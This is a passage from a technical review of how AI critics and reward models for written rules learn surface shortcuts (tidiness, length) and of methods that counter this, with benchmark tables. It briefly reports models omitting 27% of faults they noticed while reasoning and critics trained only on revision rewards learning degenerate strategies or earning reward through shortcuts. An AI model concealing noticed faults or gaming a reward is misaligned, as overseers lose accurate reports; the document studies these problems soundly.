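This happened in 2,158 pairs, or 49.05%. The models criticised only the clean request in just 6 pairs. Their successes therefore can't come from criticising everything.

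The paired score is the same measure as the share of vulnerability pairs a detector gets right. It is useful only if the two texts in each pair match on the surface. On ordinary correction pairs, the critic with the 90% and 5% flag rates would score at least 85%. On pairs with matching surfaces, it would score between 35% and 45%, depending on how often it gets both texts in a pair wrong.

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with images and compares 639 valid ones with faulty versions. The last column shows the faults caught minus the false alarms, to correct for random flagging.

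| Model | Faults caught | Valid questions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 40.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 38.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 37.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 20.3% | 35.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3% | 2.0% | 32.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% | 30.8 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 24.3 points |

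The largest Qwen model looks far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on faulty questions alone. Counting false alarms removes most of that lead, though a company that can tolerate false alarms might still prefer Qwen. The versions in these pairs look less alike than those in RPCBench, because some faulty versions have a blurred, missing or unrelated image. A model could notice a blurred image without working out whether the question still has an answer.

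The models may have reported so few faults in these benchmarks partly because they were reluctant to criticise. Neither benchmark told them to look for faults. In RPCBench, seven models with readable reasoning omitted from their answers 27% of the faults they had noticed while reasoning.

Li and colleagues also found that some questions labelled as correct in their source data were ambiguous or contradictory. They kept a question as valid only if two independent checks agreed. Texts labelled as clean for a rule critic need similar checks, since reviewers miss violations too.

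### Traces in rewritten test texts

A test can introduce its own shortcut. If a tester writes all the polished violating texts but takes the polished compliant ones from real corrections, the critic may respond to the tester's style instead of the promise. Invented typing errors can also be a problem, since they may look different from those of a hurried support agent. Chen and colleagues used two language models to write their requests and had each model review the other's work, but they warn that traces of the models' style may remain.

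Planted failures can be easier to recognise than natural ones. In another of Xu and Gao's datasets, 108 failures were planted and 55 occurred naturally. A classifier that used only the words of the current turn located 65.7% of the planted failures but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted failures and 54.5% of the natural ones. Every coding failure in that dataset was planted, so subject matter may explain part of the difference. In a separate set of 468 failures from a single field, though, the words of a turn still helped to locate planted failures but not natural ones.

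To check for such traces, Srikanth and Rudinger ran a word-based model, trained on the original data, on their rewritten examples. It was right on only 16% of the SNLI examples and 24.3% of the others, so the rewriting hadn't added obvious words that revealed the new labels. One researcher wrote the examples, and another labelled them without seeing the intended answer. For the refund texts, a tester could also train a small classifier to tell rewritten texts from originals, much as OpenAI did with tampered code. Passing every text through the same rewriting process, including those that need no change, would make any remaining traces less informative.

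Real texts are the best check on the constructed ones. A company's records probably include some polished drafts that a reviewer rejected for a premature refund promise, and some rough drafts that passed without changes. There may be only a few dozen of each, too few for precise flag rates. But if the critic flags 40% of the constructed polished violations and 85% of the real ones, the tester should suspect a problem with the constructed texts before suspecting one with the critic.

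## Collecting and training so that surface changes carry no signal

A developer can break the link between surface features and labels while collecting the data, or train the critic so that relying on the link does not help it during training. None of the studies below trained a critic on human correction pairs. Their results come from related systems, such as models that write answers, reward models, sentiment classifiers, and critics of code and mathematics.

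### Asking for the smallest repair

The simplest remedy is to tell the people writing corrections to change only the words that break the cited rule and leave every other fault in place. The rejected refund draft then becomes "hi, sorry about that!! i will check your order and if it qualifies we will refund you". The greeting, capitalization and exclamation marks are the same in both texts, so a critic can't use them to tell the two apart.

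The closest test of this idea concerns models that write answers. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve each answer with minimal changes, a method they call CLAIR. They then trained Llama to prefer the revision to the original, and compared this with training on three other sets of pairs built from the same prompts. For each set, the table shows how similar the two answers in a pair were and how much the best version of the trained model gained on the June and August 2024 editions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

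| How the pair arose | Words in common | Characters changed | Best gain, June | Best gain, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | 7.65 points | 5.95 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two Llama answers | 39% | 1,258 | 4.65 points | 5.35 points |
| A judge has picked between two other models' answers | 18% | 1,203 | 2.70 points | 4.80 points |
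| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new answer, which always wins | 24% | 1,607 | 2.45 points | 5.05 points |

The first and last rows are the cleanest comparison, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answer in both. With the training method that worked best for CLAIR, training on the revised pairs raised the June score by up to 7.65 points, while training on the newly written answers lowered it by at least 1.70. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that training picks up any difference between the two answers, and more of those differences are irrelevant when the second answer is written from scratch.

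CLAIR's lead over ordinary pairs is less secure. On the August edition it was 0.6 points, less than the typical variation between checkpoints of a single training run. The lead also depended on the training method. With DPO, a widely used method, training on CLAIR pairs raised the score on the June edition by 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for ordinary pairs.

CLAIR's revisions were not minimal enough for training a rule critic, either. The prompt asked for more clarity, correctness and engagement. In one published example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the count of Paris restaurants but also added a remark about the city's fame for food. A reviewer enforcing a single rule could make much smaller changes.

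Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that strictly minimal edits, which swap only a few words, often produce unnatural text with little variety. One such edit turned a complaint about a film into praise for its "loose collection of intelligible analogies". They instead keep the subject matter of a review, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and have a language model tuned on reviews of the opposite sentiment write a new sentence around it.

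Sentiment classifiers trained with these looser rewrites beat classifiers trained with automatic minimal edits on every test but one, where they matched the best. They also beat classifiers trained with human edits on most tests outside film reviews, but not on tests that people wrote by editing. Howard and colleagues still found that rewrites should stay fairly close to the original.

For correction pairs, the two findings are compatible if reviewers keep the style fixed and vary the repair. Some reviewers could make the refund conditional, others could delete the promise, and others could say that the order has already passed its check. A critic trained on all of these corrections would be less likely to treat the word "if" as a sign of a compliant reply.

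*RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds training examples from an image-search system's own mistakes, such as returning a picture of a girl in a red shirt on the wrong kind of swing. A language model checks that the result really is wrong. An editing model then produces several corrected versions, and the program keeps the one closest to the original. RePair had the best top-ranked results among the methods compared, using 107,000 synthetic examples, 26% to 75% fewer than comparable methods. A company could likewise ask reviewers to make minimal edits only to the drafts that its critic misjudged.

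### Tidying first and repairing second

Reviewers can't send a customer a reply that begins "hi, sorry about that!!", so if they made only minimal corrections, they would have extra work to do before sending it. Editing in two stages avoids most of that work.

1. The reviewer fixes the style of the rejected draft and leaves the violation alone, which gives "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. We will refund you today." The reviewer saves this version.
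2. The reviewer repairs the violation, which gives "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. I will check your order, and if it qualifies we will refund you."

The saved version and the final reply form the training pair. Both have the reviewer's greeting and punctuation, so those features don't distinguish one from the other. The company also gets a reply it can send. The extra work is saving one more version and checking that the reviewer has not already softened the promise in the first stage.

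This procedure is a proposal and has no published test. One weakness is that both texts in every pair are polished, so the critic never sees untidy text in training and might handle real first drafts badly. Adding the original drafts to the training data would bring the shortcut back, because every untidy text in the data would then contain a violation.

### Making edited texts break the rule half the time

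Two more kinds of record can supply the missing combinations: style-only edits, like those used in testing, and inserted violations, which add a breach to a text that had none. The four refund texts give the following records.

| Record | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "hi, sorry about that!! we will refund you today" (violated) | "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. I will check your order, and if it qualifies we will refund you." (not violated) |
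| Style-only edit of a rejected draft | "hi, sorry about that!! we will refund you today" (violated) | "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. We will refund you today." (violated) |
| Style-only edit of an accepted draft | "hi, sorry about that!! i will check your order and if it qualifies we will refund you" (not violated) | "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. I will check your order, and if it qualifies we will refund you." (not violated) |
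| Inserted violation | "hi, sorry about that!! i will check your order and if it qualifies we will refund you" (not violated) | "Hello, I am sorry about the delay. We will refund you today." (violated) |

If a dataset contains only corrections, every edited text is compliant. With equal numbers of corrections, style-only edits of compliant texts and style-only edits of violating texts, the compliant share of edited texts falls to 67%. Adding the same number of edits that insert violations lowers it to 50%. The unedited texts are then also 50% compliant, so knowing whether a text was edited no longer helps a critic predict the verdict. Two of the four kinds of edit change the label, so the edit sensitivity is one half, the value Gardner and colleagues recommend.

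The reviewer has to tidy the text while inserting the violation, as in the last row. If reviewers inserted violations only into replies that were already polished, 50% of edited texts would still be compliant. But 60% of polished texts would be compliant, compared with only 33% of untidy ones, so the critic could keep using untidiness as a sign of a violation.

Inserted violations are needed to balance the data, because style-only edits can only weaken the link between style and violations. But style-only edits of rejected drafts preserve promises that support agents really made, whereas people who invent violations may write them in a recognisable way. OpenAI's contractors tried to hide their inserted bugs for this reason. Such traces should be weaker if the same reviewers produce all four kinds of record and copy the wording of inserted promises from real rejected drafts.

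All of this follows from the argument about one-way editing and still needs testing. A company could train one critic on corrections alone and another on the same number of records of all four kinds, then compare their surface effects in the two-by-two test. The main drawback is the extra labour, since everyday reviewing produces only one of the four kinds. Someone must also confirm that the accepted drafts comply, and keep the inserted violations away from customers.

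A scorer trained on pairs needs a different label for style-only edits, because neither text is better with respect to the rule. Developers can mark such a pair as a tie and set the target probability to one half:

$$\text{loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P)$$

Here $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the edited text is better. The loss is lowest when $P$ is 0.5, meaning the two scores are equal. Training therefore penalises the scorer for rewarding a greeting or a capital letter.

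*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that uses ties and deliberately worsened answers. A language model lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. To produce ties, Crome pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well scorers rank answers, rose by up to 5.4%, with gains of 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These figures measure the whole method, so they don't show how much the ties contributed.

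Crome's ties don't require a list of suspect features, whereas *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) builds altered examples against specific biases its researchers had already identified. A rule critic could borrow Crome's approach by attaching the rule about competitors to both refund texts and labelling both "not violated". This takes almost no extra work, but the critic's input includes the rule, so it could still learn to flag untidy texts whenever the rule mentions refunds. Irrelevant rules can therefore supplement style-only edits but not replace them.

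### Marking the passage and the rule

Developers can also make the labels more specific. After finishing a correction, the reviewer marks which of the highlighted changes repair a violation, and of which rule. In the refund pair, the reviewer would link "we will refund you today" to the refund rule and mark the changes to the greeting and punctuation as incidental. Training then rewards the critic only for flagging the marked passage under the right rule, so it gets no reward for flagging "!!", even though the reviewer deleted it.

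*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a model can learn the wrong reason for a preference when the labels don't give one. The model has to infer the reason from patterns across many pairs. If most of the preferred answers are polite, it may give politeness more weight everywhere, even where politeness played no part in the preference. The paper's argument is about general preferences, but it applies equally to reviewers who always write "Hello".

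No published study appears to have compared passage-level with whole-text labels for critics, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Passage-level labels also teach the critic where to point but not when to raise a flag, so it could still react to exclamation marks and then quote the refund promise. Training would penalise this only on texts where untidiness and violations don't occur together, such as the tidied reply with a premature promise.

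This takes reviewers' time, and some cases are awkward to record. An omission leaves no passage to mark, so the record needs a separate label for missing content. Some edits serve two purposes, such as deleting "today", which weakens the promise and shortens the sentence.

### Training against a surface-only model

If a company already has thousands of ordinary correction pairs, it can change the training method instead of the data. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a simple model on the known shortcut alone and then freeze it. They combine its predictions with the main model's while training the main model, then use the main model alone.

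For a critic with two labels, let $p$ be the critic's probability that the text breaks the rule, and $b$ the frozen surface-only model's probability. The combined probability is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)(1-b)}$$

Training compares $\hat{p}$ with the correct label but adjusts only the critic. For each text, the critic's training signal is the label (1 for "violated", 0 for "not violated") minus $\hat{p}$. If the surface-only model already predicts the label well, this signal is small, so training does little to teach the critic the same surface features.

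In the invented collection of 1,000 refund pairs, 300 misspelt texts break the rule and 50 obey it, so the surface-only model gives a misspelt text a 0.857 probability of breaking the rule. Suppose the critic has learned nothing yet and gives every text a probability of 0.5.

| Misspelt texts | Number | Total push, ordinary training | Total push, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 300 | 300 × 0.5 = +150 | 300 × 0.143 = +43 |
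| Compliant | 50 | 50 × −0.5 = −25 | 50 × −0.857 = −43 |
| **Net** | **350** | **+125** | **0** |

Ordinary training pushes the critic to flag misspelt texts. Combined training adds an equal push in the opposite direction, so misspelling by itself has no net effect on what the critic learns. The critic can still lower its error by learning to detect the refund promise, which distinguishes the 300 violating texts from the 50 compliant ones.

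The multiplication is exactly right only if the surface features and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. Otherwise, the main model can overcorrect. In one of Clark and colleagues' experiments, a second clue marked the cases where the shortcut was unreliable, and the main model learned to cancel the frozen model's prediction. It gave the label suggested by the shortcut a probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

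Their refinement lets the main model adjust how much weight the frozen shortcut model gets on each input. It replaces $b$ with $b^{g(x)}$ and $1-b$ with $(1-b)^{g(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is a learned non-negative number. When $g(x)=1$, the formula is unchanged, and when $g(x)=0$, it ignores the shortcut model. Training sometimes drives $g(x)$ to zero, which brings back ordinary training, so they add a penalty that keeps the shortcut model's contribution from fading.

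The table gives scores out of 100 on tests where the shortcut no longer works.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Simple product | Learned trust with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, with an artificial clue added | The clue word | 69.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Inference with BERT | Words shared by both sentences | 62.4 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Questions about images | First words of the question | 39.2 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
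| Questions about a passage containing a decoy sentence | Words shared with the question | 42.5 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| Trivia questions about places | Type of name | 41.2 | 44.4 | 47.8 |

Both methods improved on ordinary training in all five cases, but the scores in the last column are optimistic because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test data. The simple product didn't need this tuning. Scores on ordinary test data usually fell, since the shortcut helps there. On questions about a passage, the penalised version lost 4.7 points on the ordinary test.

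The method works poorly on correction pairs when surface features predict nearly every label. If $b$ is 0.99 for almost every violating text and 0.01 for almost every compliant one, the size of the push on an untrained critic shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, and the critic learns very little. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, in which the main model no longer learns much from examples the frozen model solves. Adding some style-only edits and inserted violations would help here too, because a surface-only model gets them wrong.

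A developer must also know which features to include in the surface-only model. Including length would remove some real evidence about the refund rule, because adding the condition that corrects the promise also makes the reply longer.

### Newer corrections to reward models

Researchers have applied related ideas to reward models, mostly to stop them favouring long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports that a 2023 study used the product method to separate length from what people wanted. The 2025 paper also notes that most such methods deal with one bias that the developer has to identify in advance.

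*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) keeps the separate bias model but replaces the product with a penalty. A small model learns to predict the reward from length alone, giving $\hat{r}$, and the reward model then minimises

$$|\rho(r, \hat{r})| + L_{\text{BT}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the actual and predicted rewards, and $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The two models take turns to train, switching every eight steps, so the penalty follows the bias as it changes. The penalty makes no distinction between length that pads an answer and length that a repair requires.

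*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) addresses flattery and formatting as well as length. For length, its method records only whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter, because exact word count is hard to predict from the model's internal representation. An audit of correction pairs produces the same kind of label when it records whether capitals or exclamation marks increased or decreased.

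Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, measure how each training pair affects the model's performance on chosen benchmarks and reweight the pairs accordingly. Their reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, gained 14.2 percentage points on the part of a benchmark where style points towards the wrong answer, and kept its overall accuracy. The same pair weights also worked on smaller and larger Gemma models without being recalculated.

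Performance fell on one group of safety questions, however, and the researchers traced this to a small class of training pairs. A second study, *One Bias After Another* (2026), reports that trying to remove length bias can reverse it, so that a reward model prefers short wrong answers to correct ones. A critic trained to ignore untidiness could similarly start to flag polished replies more often than untidy ones. The surface effect calculated from the four flag rates in the two-by-two test would then be negative.

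### Adding written critiques to a scorer's input

A scorer might rely less on surface features if it could read an assessment of the content. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers. A language model wrote a critique of each answer, covering points such as whether the answer was truthful and followed the instructions. The reward model then read each answer with its critique and gave the answer a score.

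The most relevant results come from RewardBench's "Chat Hard" questions, where the worse answer often has attractive superficial qualities. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of a reward model built on LLaMA 2 7B from 64% to 70%, of one built on a 35-billion-parameter base model from 69% to 80%, and of one built on Command R, a further-trained version of that base model, from 74% to 82%. Critiques by LLaMA 2 7B Chat, which were poorer, lowered the first model's accuracy from 64% to 49%.

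Critiques lowered Command R's accuracy in 26 of 30 comparisons across six critique writers and five sets of questions, and all four improvements were on Chat Hard. Critiques may help against attractive wrong answers but interfere with a scorer that is already good. GPT-4 Turbo was also stronger than any of the three models it helped, so the gains may come from its knowledge of the right answer rather than from better training on the pairs.

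The method moves part of the problem to the critique writer, which has to assess every new text as well as the training texts. If the critique writer wrongly flags an untidy text as breaking the refund rule, the scorer will treat that flag as evidence of a violation. A critique writer that was never trained on the correction pairs would at least not have learned the shortcut from them.

### Rewarding a critic for the result

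A critic can also train without labels for its comments if a program can test whether the comments led to a better result. Xie, Chen and colleagues did this for code with a method called CTRL, in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

1. A generator model writes a solution to a programming problem.
2. The critic writes several critiques, each with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
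3. The generator revises the solution once for each critique.
4. A program runs the revised solutions. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes critiques more likely if they earned more than the group's average, and less likely if they earned less.

If one of four critiques leads to a passing solution, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful critique gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. Critiques that address only spacing and variable names will rarely turn a failing program into a passing one, so this training will rarely reinforce them.

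The critic and the generator were both Qwen2.5-Coder models. Before reinforcement learning, the critic was trained on example critiques that a model had written with access to the test results. The table shows the results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems.

| Critic | Solutions correct | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
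| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Trained on example critiques only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

CTRL and GPT-4o repaired about the same number of wrong solutions, but CTRL's comments damaged fewer correct ones. After five rounds of comments and revisions, CTRL reached 16.24%. A critic trained to imitate example critiques repaired more wrong solutions than the untrained critic but also damaged more correct ones, so the critic's usefulness came from the reward.

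The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On MBPP+, a set of easier problems, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 78.8%. On LiveCodeBench it rose from 30.5% to 33.2%, but the share of solutions that ran out of time also rose, from 10.5% to 16.6%.

This reward doesn't require every comment to be true. A critique with one useful comment and three nitpicks earns the full reward if the revised program passes. A comment lowers the critic's reward only if it leads the generator to break the program. CTRL's low rate of damage is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't measure how many spurious flags the critic raises.

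Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found a related weakness in mathematics. Critics rewarded only for the revised answer came to either leave wrong answers alone or spoil correct ones. Depending on the exact reward, they got better at judging correct answers and worse at judging wrong ones, or the reverse. Xi and colleagues therefore first reward the critic for a correct verdict on the original answer, then add the reward for the revision. With a 3-billion-parameter model on a mathematics benchmark, the critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for CTRL's method. The revised answers improved less, from 46.1% correct to 48.6%.

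Both methods depend on a check that doesn't share the critic's faults, such as a test suite or an answer key, where tidy code or a neat layout doesn't change the result. Most written rules have no such check. After a critic comments on a refund reply and a model revises it, someone still has to decide whether the new version promises money too early. If another model trained on the same correction pairs makes that decision, a critique that leads only to a new greeting could receive the full reward.

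Human reviewers could judge the revisions instead, but reinforcement learning needs many thousands of judgements, and the Wikipedia study suggests that readers favour polished rewrites. The verdict reward in *Critique-RL* has the same limit, because the correct verdicts for a written rule would have to come from labelled texts. If those texts are ordinary correction pairs, a critic can earn the reward by detecting untidiness. A program can check some rules directly, such as a word limit or a banned phrase, but a company hardly needs a critic for those.
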